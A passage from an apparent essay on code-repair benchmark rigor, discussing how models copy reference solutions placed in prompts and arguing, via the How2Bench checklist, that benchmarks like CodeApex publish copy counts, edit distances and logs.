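Some of the 18 matches in the first row are probably the model's own repairs, since it produced 8 such matches without seeing the reference. The 12 in the other rows are almost certainly copies. A study of adaptation would focus mainly on those rows, where the model has to do more than copy a changed line.

In *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and drew up How2Bench, a checklist of 55 criteria for designing, running and releasing them. The criteria include defining the capabilities a benchmark tests. Of the 30 representative benchmarks they examined closely, 20% hadn't done this explicitly. For a repair benchmark with a reference solution in the prompt, "code correction" is too vague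 a definition, because it could mean either repairing the code unaided or adapting the reference.

How2Bench also calls for public prompts and detailed experiment logs. Cao and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks didn't disclose their prompts and 80% provided no logs. Outsiders who had the models' outputs and the references could count copies themselves and try a different copy check. If designers keep the references private to protect the test, as CodeApex's do, they have to publish the counts and distances instead.

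In their guidance on construct validity, Bean and colleagues recommend an error analysis that looks for failures caused by something other than the ability under test. For CodeApex, that would mean publishing the missing counts of failed tests, outputs over the edit limit and exact matches. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. Reviewers could find disguised copies that a copy check missed, but they couldn't tell whether a model had copied an exact match or produced it independently.

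Cao and colleagues acknowledge that rigor takes time, and rank their criteria by importance so that designers can set priorities. On that basis, reporting the number of copies should come first, because a benchmark with a copy check has already identified them and only needs to add the total. Calculating distances also takes little compute, while runs without the reference take more.
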